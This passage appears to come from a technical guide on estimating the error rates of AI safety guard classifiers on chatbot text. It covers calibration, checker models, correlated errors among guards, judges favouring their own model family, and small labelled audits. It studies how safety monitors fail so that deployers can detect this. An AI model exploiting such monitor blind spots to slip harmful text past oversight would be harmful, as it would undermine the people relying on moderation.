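Sampling noise alone would give about 0.8, so PAPE came close to the best possible result. Average thresholded confidence, which did well on images, was barely better than assuming no change. Most of the researchers worked for NannyML, which has an interest in these methods, but the kind of shift they tested is a more important reservation. People answered similar census questions every year, so nearly every later record had close counterparts among the earlier ones.

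PAPE and importance weighting both assume covariate shift, meaning that a given text is equally likely to be harmful in either sample. Both also need every kind of machine text to occur in the human sample, but machine texts may have few close counterparts there. If no human comment resembles a twelve-paragraph answer about explosives, for example, there is no label to give more weight to. The weights also become extreme where the two samples barely overlap.

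Suppose the domain classifier can tell most comments from chatbot answers. It gives 1% of the 10,000 comments a 98.9% chance of being machine-written, so their weight is 0.989 ÷ 0.011, or 90. The other 9,900 get a weight of about 0.1. The effective sample size measures how many equally weighted labels would give an equally precise estimate:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

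The weights add up to 100 × 90 + 9,900 × 0.1 = 9,990, and their squares add up to about 810,100. Dividing 9,990² by 810,100 gives about 123. The deployer has labelled 10,000 comments, but 100 of them carry 90% of the weight, so the sample is about as informative as 123 equally weighted labels.

With 123 labels, an error rate of 10% has a standard error of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 0.3 with 10,000 labels. The estimate of the miss rate is much less precise because it uses only the harmful texts. If a tenth of the effective sample is harmful, that leaves about 12 texts, and a miss rate of 20% has a standard error of more than 11 points. The weights are also uncertain. If the domain classifier gave those hundred comments a 99.5% chance instead of 98.9%, each one's weight would rise from 90 to 199.

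Weighting on the guard's decisions instead of the texts gives the deployer a much larger effective sample. Flagged comments get a weight of 20 ÷ 12.5 = 1.6 and unflagged ones 80 ÷ 87.5 = 0.91, so the 10,000 comments have an effective sample size of about 9,500. But the estimate is (450 × 1.6 + 200 × 0.91) ÷ 10,000, or 9.0%, the same as from calibrated confidence, because both methods assume that precision is stable. Weighting on the full text makes a more plausible assumption but leaves too few useful labels. A compromise is to weight on a few features that matter for harm, such as topic and swearing, and ignore differences in style, but the deployer has to know which features matter.

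*Expectation Consistency Loss* is also designed to avoid matching whole texts, since only the average chance of harm at each score has to match. The method adds a second output to a classifier to estimate the chance of each label for each item. During training, it penalises differences between the source and target averages of that output at the same confidence. It does not weight the examples, so it avoids the problem of extreme weights.

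A deployer could use the same comparison as a warning sign. If the second output averages 70% for comments scoring 0.8 and 30% for chatbot answers scoring 0.8, the curve has probably drifted. But the second output was trained on labelled comments and shares most of the classifier's network. It may therefore make the same errors as the guard on machine text, and show no difference even when the curve has drifted.

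### How well moderators' confidence matches their accuracy

Every estimator in this section would work better if guards were well calibrated. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) measured the calibration of six general-purpose language models acting as content moderators. The test had about 200 items from each of seven safety benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful. Each model either flagged an item or left it, and its confidence was the probability it assigned to that choice.

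All six models were overconfident. The last column of the table, calculated from Hu's figures, is the true error rate minus the calibration error. This is roughly the error rate that would have been estimated from average confidence, assuming the models were overconfident at every confidence level.

| Model | False-positive rate | Miss rate | Calibration error, all items | Harmful items | Harmless items | True error rate | Error rate implied by confidence |
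|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 9% | 0.126 | 0.080 | 0.172 | 14% | 1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% | 0.168 | 0.073 | 0.264 | 17% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 26% | 0.195 | 0.250 | 0.139 | 21% | 1% |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 10% | 0.197 | 0.085 | 0.322 | 26% | 6% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% | 0.127 | 0.310 | 0.063 | 32% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% | 0.368 | 0.030 | 0.730 | 46% | 10% |

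Llama-3.1-8B had a calibration error of 0.03 on harmful items and 0.73 on harmless ones, because it flagged nearly everything as harmful with high confidence. A deployer who checked its calibration only on harmful examples would have missed the problem.

A model with a low overall calibration error can still be a poor moderator. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest calibration error of the five models that Hu ranked, yet it missed 54% of harmful items. (Qwen2.5-32B's error was slightly lower, but Hu left it out of the ranking because parts of its test ran at a different numerical precision.) Ranking the models by confidence would also have wrongly put Llama ahead of OLMo, since Llama's implied error rate is half of OLMo's but its true error rate is much higher.

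Hu also asked the models to rate their confidence from 1 to 10. These ratings were better calibrated than the probabilities for all six models. Llama's calibration error, for example, was 0.19 with the ratings and 0.37 with the probabilities. But the probabilities were better at separating correct decisions from mistakes. The ratings might therefore work better for average confidence, which depends on calibration, and the probabilities for average thresholded confidence, which depends more on ranking correct decisions above mistakes.

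Even the ranking was only moderately useful. When Hu set aside the least confident half of the decisions, Gemma's error rate on the rest fell from 17% to 8%, but OLMo's was still about 25%. Many of OLMo's mistakes were among its most confident decisions, where these estimators can't detect them.

Four dedicated guards were better calibrated on average, with a mean calibration error of 0.13 on benchmarks without known overlap with their training data, against 0.205 for the general-purpose models. All four also had fewer false positives than the general-purpose average. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items, and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm. Hu's test sets mix human and machine text, so the results don't show how much calibration changes between the two.

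### What temperature scaling repairs

To correct overconfidence, temperature scaling converts each score to log-odds, divides it by a single number T and converts the result back to a probability. A T above 1 moves every score towards 0.5. Hu's fitted values of T ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama. A score of 0.99 becomes 0.85 with OLMo's value and 0.62 with Llama's.

This correction reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, depending on the model. It changed no decisions, because every score stayed on the same side of 0.5, and it kept the scores in the same order. Llama still flagged 85% of harmless items, but its confidence now reflected the low precision of its flags. Its error rates imply a precision of only about 52% on a balanced test set.

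Temperature scaling doesn't change how examples rank by confidence when there are two classes, so it has no effect on estimates from average thresholded confidence, but it can greatly improve estimates from average confidence. A deployer whose decision threshold isn't 0.5 has to apply the same scaling to the threshold.

A single temperature can't correct every kind of miscalibration. The guard in the running example is overconfident that flagged comments are harmful, scoring them 0.84 when 64% are harmful. But it is underconfident that unflagged comments are harmless, scoring them 0.05 when 2.3% are harmful. A temperature of 2.9 would lower 0.84 to 0.64, but it would also raise 0.05 to 0.26, more than ten times the true share. Dividing every score's odds of harm by about 2.7 works much better, giving 0.66 and 0.02, because this guard's scores are too high throughout rather than too extreme.

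A single correction for all classes is least accurate for the rare ones. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) found that it left large estimation errors for the rarer classes in medical images, and fitted separate parameters for each class instead. Harmful text is usually the rarer class for a guard, so a correction that works for most texts may still give a poor estimate of the miss rate.

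The labels used to fit the correction matter as much as its form. Hu fitted each temperature on half of the items and tested it on the other half, so both halves contained the same mix of text. A deployer who fits the temperature on human comments and applies it to machine text does not have that match. Fitting on poorly matched text can make calibration worse, as it did for Llama Guard 3 when Liu and colleagues used unrelated prompts.

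## Using a second model to check the guard's decisions

When a guard is confidently wrong, its scores alone make it look accurate. A second model, called the checker here, may classify the same texts differently. The deployer runs both models on the machine texts and counts how often their decisions differ, which requires no labels.

### What disagreement proves

Every text is either harmful or harmless, so exactly one of the two models is wrong whenever they disagree. When they agree, both are right or both are wrong. It follows that:

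guard's error rate = disagreement rate − checker's error rate + 2 × (share of texts that both get wrong)

Suppose the guard and the checker disagree on 12% of the machine texts, and the checker is wrong on at most 4%. The guard's error rate is then between 8% and 16%. If the checker is wrong on the full 4%, the guard's error rate is 8% if it gets all of those texts right, 16% if it gets them all wrong, and 8.7% if the two models make mistakes independently. Even 8% is above the 6.5% measured on human comments, so the deployer would know that the guard had become less accurate.

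The bound is less informative about each kind of error separately. Suppose the checker calls 1,000 of the 2,000 flagged texts harmless and 200 of the 8,000 unflagged texts harmful, and up to 400 of its decisions are wrong. The guard could then have between 600 and 1,400 false positives, so its precision lies between 30% and 70%. It could have missed anywhere from 0 to 600 harmful texts, for a miss rate as high as 37.5%.

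Without a limit on the checker's error rate, the disagreement rate doesn't bound the guard's error rate. If the two models disagree on 12% of texts, the guard could be right about every text and the checker wrong about 12%, or the guard could be wrong about every text and the checker wrong about 88%. The two error rates must add up to at least 12%, so at least one of them is 6% or more.

The deployer can measure the checker's error rate on the labelled comments, but that rate may change on machine text, as the guard's does. Some checkers are also poor from the start. *aipsy-judge* (2026) tested open models as judges of whether chatbots' answers were psychologically safe. Three models, from the Qwen3 and Phi-4 families, caught between 0% and 2% of the failures because they gave nearly every answer a high score. If a checker labels everything harmless, the disagreement rate equals the guard's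 flag rate.

Other researchers use agreement to predict accuracy rather than to bound it. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) points out that agreement between two neural networks, unlike accuracy, can be measured on unlabelled data from a new source. Predictions from unlabelled data are often good on average, but *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) found that they were further off when the true error was higher. They are therefore least reliable after a large shift, when the deployer most needs them.

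### Predicting whether each decision is right

A checker can also take both the text and the guard's decision as input and estimate whether the decision is right. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) of Microsoft tested this approach for services whose privacy rules forbid people from reading what users write.

They ran three guards on 13 labelled datasets and recorded which decisions were right. The datasets covered harmful requests, jailbreaks, malicious instructions hidden in other text, attempts to extract information, and ordinary questions. For each dataset, they built checkers from the other twelve and tested them on the one left out, so the test texts never came from a source used to build the checkers.

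One checker was GPT-5.4, prompted with ten labelled examples. Three were smaller language models fine-tuned for the task, and another was a small neural network that used a numerical representation of the text. The table gives the share of guard decisions that each checker judged correctly, averaged over the datasets. The first row shows the result of trusting every decision, which equals the guard's own accuracy.

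| | Granite Guardian | Qwen3Guard | gpt-oss-safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust every decision | 58% | 68% | 69% |
| GPT-5.4 with ten examples | 84% | 76% | 82% |
| Phi-4, fine-tuned | 73% | 76% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 72% | 70% | 71% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 64% | 65% | 68% |
| Small neural network | 73% | 71% | 70% |

The largest gain was about 26 percentage points, for GPT-5.4 checking the weakest guard. Gains were smaller for the two stronger guards, and the fine-tuned Llama did slightly worse on both than the rule of trusting every decision. These results are averages, and checking failed to help on some datasets. On Qwen3Guard's decisions, GPT-5.4 with these examples beat that rule on only 6 of the 13 datasets.

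A checker that calls a decision wrong is in effect choosing the opposite label, so the disagreement bound applies to these checkers too. The best result in the table, 84%, corresponds to an error rate of 16%. A deployer who knew the checker's error rate could place the guard's error rate within a range up to 32 percentage points wide.

The checkers that returned probabilities were badly calibrated on the unseen datasets. (GPT-5.4 gave only verdicts.) The lowest expected calibration error was 0.206, for Phi-4 checking gpt-oss-safeguard, so even for that pair, an accuracy estimate based on average probability could be off by up to 21 percentage points.

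The second models' ranking of decisions was more useful. When Faulkner and colleagues sorted gpt-oss-safeguard's decisions by Phi-4's probability, the guard was correct about 37 percentage points more often in the top fifth than in the bottom fifth. With the best checker for each guard, they could accept 24% to 36% of decisions while keeping the error rate among those at or below 10%. But they needed the test labels to find the cut-off, and a deployer doesn't have those labels. Faulkner and colleagues recommend using the method to choose which decisions to pass to a stronger evaluator, and advise against reading the probabilities as estimates of the guard's accuracy.

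The experiment tests checkers on new kinds of prompts, while the deployer needs to check chatbot answers. Many of the datasets contain prompts, and the instructions to GPT-5.4 describe each text as a user's prompt. A checker built from human comments might do better or worse on chatbot answers than these results suggest.

### Checking the guard from the inside

Sandoval and Topcu's method, Regime-Conditional Verification, checks a guard's verdict using the guard's internal state, the numbers it computes just before giving the verdict. For two of their three guards, this state is a list of 4,096 numbers. A probe, here a logistic regression on those numbers, estimates the probability that the verdict agrees with the deployer's written policy. If the estimate is below one half, the system reverses the verdict.

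The method uses one probe for "safe" verdicts and another for "unsafe" ones. Different clues matter in each case because a wrong "safe" verdict means the guard missed harm, while a wrong "unsafe" verdict means it flagged something harmless. Separate probes matched the policy more often than a single shared probe in all 60 comparisons.

The method improved all three guards on two datasets of prompts and responses. The probes caught between 29% and 81% of the harmful responses that the guards had missed. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the Beaver guard's agreement with the policy rose from 79% to 92%, but its false-positive rate also rose, from 1.8% to 8.8%.

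Those figures measure agreement with GPT-5-Nano, a language model that applied the policy and supplied the probes' training labels. Agreement with human labels rose in only four of the six combinations of guard and dataset. WildGuard's fell from 98.7% to 95.7% on WildGuardMix. WildGuard had been trained on part of that dataset, so its starting figure was probably inflated, but GPT-5-Nano itself agreed with the human labels only 93% of the time. A checker trained on another model's labels also learns that model's mistakes.

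The same probes can monitor traffic for missed harm, which the guard's flag rate does not measure. Suppose 500 harmless, unflagged texts in the running example's source sample are replaced by harmful texts that the guard also leaves unflagged. The guard still flags 1,250 of the 10,000 texts (12.5%), but misses rise from 200 to 700, and the miss rate rises from 20% to 47%.

The probes might give those 500 "safe" verdicts a lower chance of being right. The monitor counts low estimates separately for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts, and a cumulative-sum test raises an alarm when they become more common. In the earlier experiment with slowly added harm, this monitor raised the alarm at a median of 11.5% of traffic. It detected all ten categories, which Sandoval and Topcu had kept out of the probes' training. Every first alarm came from the "safe" verdicts, correctly indicating missed harm. When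 Sandoval and Topcu instead added harmless texts that the guard wrongly flagged, every first alarm came from the "unsafe" verdicts.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test did almost as well as the probes and raised fewer false alarms, so the probes' main advantage is that they indicate which kind of mistake has become more common. They could also estimate how common it is, but, as with other confidence-based estimates, only while they stay calibrated. Their calibration error was just over 0.01 on data like their training data.

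The method has two demanding requirements:

- **Access to the guard's internals.** A deployer who uses a hosted guard usually gets only scores or verdicts. When the probes had only Llama Guard 3's score for PKU-SafeRLHF responses, they caught 22% of the missed harmful ones instead of 70%, because most misses had confident "safe" scores.
- **Labelled examples of the policy.** For PKU-SafeRLHF, the researchers used about 13,000 labelled responses to train and calibrate the probes.

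Those examples were already machine-written, and the new categories came from the same dataset as the ordinary traffic. A deployer who has labels only for human comments would have to train the probes on those comments and hope they still work on chatbot answers.

### When both models make the same mistake

A checker is of little use if it misses the same texts as the guard. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. It works equally well for harmful texts that a guard and a checker both pass:

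share that both miss = m₁m₂ + r × √(m₁(1 − m₁)) × √(m₂(1 − m₂))

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates, and r is the correlation between the models' mistakes on harmful texts. If the mistakes are independent, r is 0 and only the first term remains. The table applies the formula to 1,000 harmful texts, of which the guard misses 200.

| Checker | Checker's miss rate | Correlation | Missed by both | Guard's misses that the checker catches |
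|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 0 | 40 | 160 |
| Same model family | 20% | 0.36 | 98 | 102 |
| Different family | 20% | 0.26 | 82 | 118 |
| Same family, more accurate | 10% | 0.36 | 63 | 137 |

The correlations of 0.36 and 0.26 are averages from an experiment in which Gorbett and colleagues used probes on 15 open models to judge factual claims. In the table, choosing a checker from another family helps less than halving the checker's miss rate. In the experiment, changing family made little difference. With one type of probe, both models in a pair accepted the same false claim 9.8% of the time when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another type, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%.

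A more accurate checker may also share more mistakes with the guard. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more alike in their wrong answers. If the correlation in the last row were 0.5 instead of 0.36, the two models would miss 80 of the same texts, and most of the advantage over a different family would be gone.

Gorbett and colleagues prove some shared errors without labels by using pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "A is larger than B" and "A is smaller than B" for two different numbers. If both models accept both claims, they must have made the same mistake. This is hard to do for a guard, because a chatbot answer has no natural counterpart that must be harmful if the answer is harmless.

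Adding more checkers doesn't solve the problem either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

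9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

All nine models were wrong on 51 questions. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such case would have been expected. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. Many of the questions divided the human annotators, but Kohli found that difficulty explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters.

Guards share mistakes on machine text too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four guards, including Llama Guard 3, with human labels on responses from four language models. On a balanced set of harmful and harmless responses, guards that were right on 51% to 59% of responses overall were right on only 17% to 30% of those that the other three all got wrong. If the guards' mistakes were independent, their accuracy would have been the same on those responses as overall. For some kinds of request,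 the guards were almost unanimous but usually wrong.

These figures are worse than a deployer should expect in ordinary use. To save labelling work, the researchers used only responses that a fifth classifier had already flagged as harmful. This removed most of the easy harmless responses and left many that were likely to mislead other classifiers too. Even so, the overlap is a reason not to treat agreement among several guards as confirmation.

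### Checkers that favour related models

The checker may be too lenient with text from models like itself. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had models from four families compare pairs of answers, none of which the judging model had written. Each family's answers got more support from the judge in that family than from the other three judges, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

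Judges may favour text from their own model family partly because they find it more predictable. They gave each word or word fragment in their own family's text about twice the probability they gave those in other text. When Awuni and colleagues adjusted for predictability, the measured family effect shrank by 61%. This suggests that a model with a different name could still favour a chatbot whose writing resembles its own, though it doesn't prove that judges prefer text because it is predictable.

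Hiding which model wrote an answer does little to stop a judge from favoring its own. In a medical study, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and revealing which model had written each answer changed this only slightly. More capable judges aren't necessarily fairer. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that they were more likely to prefer their own answer when it was wrong and the alternative was right.

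All three studies tested judgments of which answer was better, not whether an answer was harmful. *MHSafeEval* (2026) looked for favouritism in harm verdicts by having GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judge replies from chatbots acting as mental-health counsellors. The two judges agreed on 60% of GPT-3.5's replies and 62% of Gemini's, and the paper concludes there was no sign of family bias. But an agreement rate doesn't show which judge was more lenient, so this is weak evidence against favouritism.

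The disagreement is more informative. Even on Gemini's replies, where they agreed most, the judges disagreed 38% of the time. Their error rates on those replies must add up to at least 38%, so at least one judge was wrong on 19% or more of them. A deployer who used one judge to check the other would learn that there were errors, but not which judge to trust.

### Correcting the checker on new text

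A deployer might try to correct for the checker's mistakes using error rates or a calibration curve measured on labelled text. This correction can fail for the same reason as a correction to the guard. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that reusing one set of measurements for answers from two different models can make the worse model look better, with high apparent confidence. A deployer comparing an old chatbot with its replacement could easily make this mistake.

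Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, measured how well corrections carry over from one kind of text to another. Their judges estimated the probability that a small language model's answer was correct, in eight areas including mathematics, summarisation and code. Afrin and Shihab fitted each correction on 24 labelled answers from one area and tested it on 24 from another. They ran 1,176 of these transfers, using 13 judges and answers from two models.

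The table covers the main 448 transfers, which used eight small judges. The average Brier score was 0.414 before correction. A negative change is an improvement.

| Correction | Fitted on | Change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Source | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt scaling | Source | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt scaling with importance weights | Source, plus unlabelled target text | −0.052 | 34% |
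| Platt scaling with the label-shift likelihood method | Source, plus unlabelled target scores | +0.023 | 49% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 target labels | −0.171 | 9% |

Platt scaling fits two numbers, one that scales the log-odds and one that shifts them. Temperature scaling fits only the first, so it was less able to pick up patterns specific to the source data.

Neither method that used unlabelled target data improved on plain Platt scaling. Importance weighting had no effect because the domain classifier could tell the areas apart almost perfectly, which made the weights extreme. Afrin and Shihab capped the largest weights, as is common in such cases, and the remaining weights were almost equal. Saerens and colleagues' likelihood method made results worse on average because more than the share of correct answers had changed. It helped in an artificial test where only that share changed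 (label shift).

Temperature scaling lowered the average Brier score from 0.414 to 0.267 with source labels and to 0.243 with target labels. A judge that always output 0.5 would score 0.25. Much of the improvement may come from moving overconfident probabilities towards 0.5, which makes them less misleading but not much more informative.

Using a correction fitted on other data was riskier for judges that were better to begin with. For four larger open judges, Platt scaling fitted on the source data made 55% of transfers worse. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, source-fitted scaling raised the Brier score by 0.052 on average, while the same method fitted on 16 target labels lowered it by 0.052.

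## Reference texts with known labels and small audits

Every estimate from unlabelled machine text depends on an assumption about what has stayed the same. With labelled machine text, the deployer can count the guard's mistakes. Labelling live traffic is slow, and privacy rules may forbid it, but the deployer can get some labelled machine text from other sources. They can use labelled collections that researchers have published, ask a chatbot questions that have harmless answers, or have a model rewrite comments that people have already labelled. They then run these texts, called a reference set, through the guard.

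### Published sets

Reference texts with known labels include Shen and colleagues' hate-speech texts and the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue collection, which labels the turns of conversations between people and chatbots as safe or unsafe. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, used 78,874 of these turns, of which 39% were unsafe. To test a guard on machine text, a deployer would keep only the chatbots' turns, run the guard on them and count the false positives and misses.

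The counts describe the guard's errors on text from the models that wrote the set, which may be years older than the deployer's chatbot. Because error rates vary so much between models, a published set is better for exposing a weakness than for estimating a current error rate. The deployer should also check that the set and the guard define harm the same way, and that the guard's developers didn't train it on the set.

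Even an old set of machine text can correct a wrong guess based on human comments. Yue and Vance asked Claude Haiku 5.5 to judge news comments, as a guard would. It wrongly flagged 12% of non-toxic comments without the word "you" or a related form, and 51% of those with four or more such words. It also overreacted to these words on Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia discussion pages, but not in the older chatbot dialogues. Results from the human forums alone would have suggested that the problem would occur in the dialogues too.

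### Answers to harmless questions

The deployer can measure the guard's false-positive rate on the current chatbot by asking the chatbot questions with harmless answers, such as how to prune a rose or fill in a tax form. Every answer the guard flags is then a false positive. Someone should skim the answers in case any are harmful, but this is much quicker than labelling live traffic.

In the running example, the guard flags 20% of the machine texts. Suppose it flags 133 of 1,000 harmless answers, a false-positive rate of 13.3%, give or take about 2 points, compared with 5% on comments. If live harmless texts get similar scores, this rules out the "more harm" explanation, in which the false-positive rate stays at 5%.

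The flag-rate equation now has two unknowns instead of three. If recall on machine text is between 50% and 100%, prevalence is between 8% and 18%, and precision is between 39% and 46%. The precision range is fairly narrow even though recall is almost unknown, because most texts are harmless and the deployer now knows how often the guard flags harmless texts.

The estimate depends on how well the harmless answers represent the harmless part of live traffic. A guard that never flags gardening advice may often flag accurate answers about drug policy or self-defence. The deployer should choose questions on the topics users ask about, including sensitive ones, in roughly the same proportions.

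### Fixed prompts and a changing model

Shire and Kim (2026) tested how well stored harmless prompts reveal a change in a guard's error rates in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. Their guards were probes that used a language model's internal state to classify prompts as harmful or harmless. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. Then they replaced the language model with a related release, such as its instruction-tuned version, and ran the same prompts through it without changing the probe or the threshold.

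A deployer who moves a guard from comments to chatbot answers faces the opposite situation, because the guard stays fixed and the texts change. But in both cases, the scores can shift while the threshold is unchanged.

The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 main cases. The largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came when the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B replaced the base model. In another case, the rate fell to about a twentieth. Yet the probes' AUC never changed by more than 0.0058. If every score rises by the same amount, the ranking, and therefore the AUC, stays the same, but more harmless prompts cross the threshold.

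Shire and Kim then compared several warning checks on 156 combinations of update, dataset and model layer. They counted a combination as damaged if its false-positive rate had at least doubled or at least halved.

| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate estimated from mean and spread of scores | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count of flagged harmless prompts | 93.6% | 88.6% |
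| Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| Large drop in AUC, or a low AUC | 1.9% | 100% |

The first check assumes that harmless prompts' scores follow a bell curve. Suppose the scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before the update, and the threshold is 2.33. About 1% of the curve lies above the threshold. If the mean rises to 0.8 and the standard deviation to 1.1 after the update, the threshold is only 1.39 standard deviations above the mean, and about 8% of the curve exceeds it. The check raises an alarm because the estimated rate has more than doubled.

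Counting flags works about as well and doesn't need the bell curve. It made some mistakes because a 1% rate on 1,000 prompts gives only about ten flags, and chance alone can change that number a lot. A guard with a 5% false-positive rate would give a steadier count.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test detected slightly more of the damage but gave false alarms on nearly half of the undamaged cases. Even with texts known to be harmless, it responds to score changes that don't affect any decision.

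The choice of harmless texts affected the results. Shire and Kim also used 250 XSTest prompts, which are harmless questions that sound dangerous. After the Mistral update, the share flagged at one layer rose from 5.3% to 48.0%. A reference set of easy questions would probably understate how often such a guard blocks legitimate ones.

### Moving the threshold

The same harmless prompts can also be used to bring the false-positive rate back to its target. Shire and Kim rescored these prompts after each update and moved the threshold so that it again flagged 1% of them. On other harmless prompts, the rate then averaged between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. In the running example, the deployer could pick the threshold that flags 5% of the chatbot's harmless answers.

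Moving the threshold until the flag rate on unlabelled live traffic matches its old value works only if the harmful share of traffic hasn't changed. When that share rose from 1% to 5% in Shire and Kim's simulations, this method set the threshold far too high. The false-positive rate fell to between 12% and 31% of its target, and the probes caught only 21% to 32% of harmful prompts.

Resetting the threshold restores the false-positive rate but not the miss rate. After the Mistral update, the classifier caught 35% of harmful prompts at the reset threshold, compared with 40% before the update.

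Harmless reference texts can't be used to measure the miss rate, which is the share of harmful texts a guard fails to flag. Two guards could give identical scores to every harmless answer while one caught all the harmful answers and the other missed them all. In Shire and Kim's experiment, the false-positive and detection rates did tend to move together. The probes caught more harm when false positives became much more common, and in the case where false positives nearly disappeared, the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. An unusually low false-positive rate is therefore worth investigating, but measuring the drop in detection requires labelled harmful prompts.

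Moving a guard classifier from comments to chatbot answers could change one error rate without changing the other. If a chatbot's harmful answers get lower scores because they are more polite than harmful comments, but its harmless answers get the usual scores, the miss rate will rise while the false-positive rate stays the same. To detect this rise, the deployer needs harmful machine text, which many current chatbots refuse to write.

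### Rewriting labelled comments

A deployer can get harmful machine text by having a model rewrite comments that people have already labelled. The guard scores each original and its rewrite, and the deployer counts the pairs that get different decisions. The rewrite is meant to keep the content of the original, so a different decision should come from the wording.

Suppose a model rewrites 1,000 harmless comments:

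| | Rewrite flagged | Rewrite not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original flagged | 30 | 20 |
| Original not flagged | 60 | 890 |

The guard flags 50 of the 1,000 harmless originals and 90 of their rewrites, so its false-positive rate rises from 5% to 9%. Rewriting changes the verdict on 80 comments, with 60 newly flagged and 20 no longer flagged. If rewriting had no effect on average, those 80 would split about evenly, and a split of 60 to 20 is very unlikely to be chance. Repeating the test with harmful comments shows how the miss rate changes, provided that the rewrites are still harmful.

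Yue and Vance used this design to test whether the word "you" itself caused Haiku's false positives. They took replies that address someone directly and that fewer than 20% of raters had called toxic. One version changed only the pronouns, so "you" became "they". In two others, Claude Sonnet 5.5 paraphrased the reply, keeping "you" in one and using the third person in the other. The table shows the share of these replies, all from deep in a discussion thread, that each model flagged.

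| Classifier | As written | Pronouns changed | Paraphrased with "you" | Paraphrased in third person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 28.4% | 19.5% | 26.7% | 18.1% |
| Sonnet | 33.6% | 21.9% | 34.4% | 22.2% |

Having a model rewrite the reply hardly changed the flag rate, but changing the pronouns lowered it by about a third. Comparing chatbot answers with unrelated comments could not have separated these effects. A deployer who suspects that a guard is too sensitive to swearing could test this by editing only the swear words.

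Other classifiers are more sensitive to rewriting. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, trained classifiers to predict traits such as age group, politics and personality from a person's writing. When GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro polished or rewrote the texts, the classifiers' F1 fell by about 6 points on average, even though the rewrites kept most of the meaning.

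The errors also leaned in consistent directions. For example, the classifiers more often labeled the writers of rewritten texts as Democrats or as older people. If rewriting similarly lowered a guard's harm scores for all texts, its false-positive rate would fall and its miss rate would rise. Sourati and colleagues didn't test guards, and the rewriting models are now old, so the 6 points can't serve as an estimate for a guard today.

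Their labels stayed correct because rewriting a text doesn't change its author's age, but a test of harm lacks this advantage because rewriting can remove an insult. Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025), in *What's Taboo for You?*, asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase sentences containing slurs and slang, without telling it to tone them down. Ten linguists then rated originals and paraphrases without knowing which was which. Only 37.9% of derogatory sentences were still derogatory after paraphrasing, and only 15.6% of taboo ones were still taboo. Inconsistent ratings could explain some of this change, but they would move sentences up the scale about as often as down, and a statistical test strongly rejected that pattern.

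Softening can make a guard look much worse than it is. Suppose a model rewrites the 1,000 harmful comments in the running example and 59% of them become harmless, matching the share of derogatory sentences that moved to a milder class in that study. The guard still catches 80% of the 410 rewrites that are still harmful and flags 5% of the 590 harmless ones, about 358 in total. A deployer who kept the old labels would calculate a miss rate of 64%, but the real rate is still 20%.

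To remedy this, people can relabel the rewrites of harmful comments without seeing the originals. The deployer can then drop the pairs whose label changed, although the remaining pairs may not be typical of harmful text. Telling the model to preserve the tone, as Yue and Vance did, may also help. Outright refusals were a smaller problem for Ferrara and colleagues, with only 232 in 70,041 paraphrases. Rewrites of harmless comments are safer to use, since softening leaves them harmless.

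Rewrites also differ from what a chatbot writes on its own. A rewritten comment is still a short remark about a news story, while a chatbot's answer may be twelve paragraphs of instructions. If the guard's label flips on many rewrites, that is good evidence that it reacts to machine wording, but a low number of flips doesn't show that it works on the chatbot's usual answers.

### How many live texts to label

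If reference texts leave the question open, the deployer can label a small random sample of live machine text, called an audit. It is best to sample flagged and unflagged texts separately, because a simple random sample contains few flagged ones. For a 95% interval, the usual approximation is:

labels needed = 3.84 × p × (1 − p) ÷ (margin of error)²

Here p is the share the deployer expects to find. A share of 50% requires the most labels, so it is the safe choice when the deployer doesn't know what to expect.

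| Quantity | Margin of error | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Precision among flagged texts | 10 points | 97 |
| Precision among flagged texts | 5 points | 385 |
| Harmful share of unflagged texts, if about 2% | 1 point | about 750 |
| Harmful share of unflagged texts, if about 2% | 0.5 points | about 3,000 |

The people who label the audit texts should follow the same written definition of harm as those who labelled the comments. Otherwise, stricter labelling in the audit could make the guard seem less accurate.

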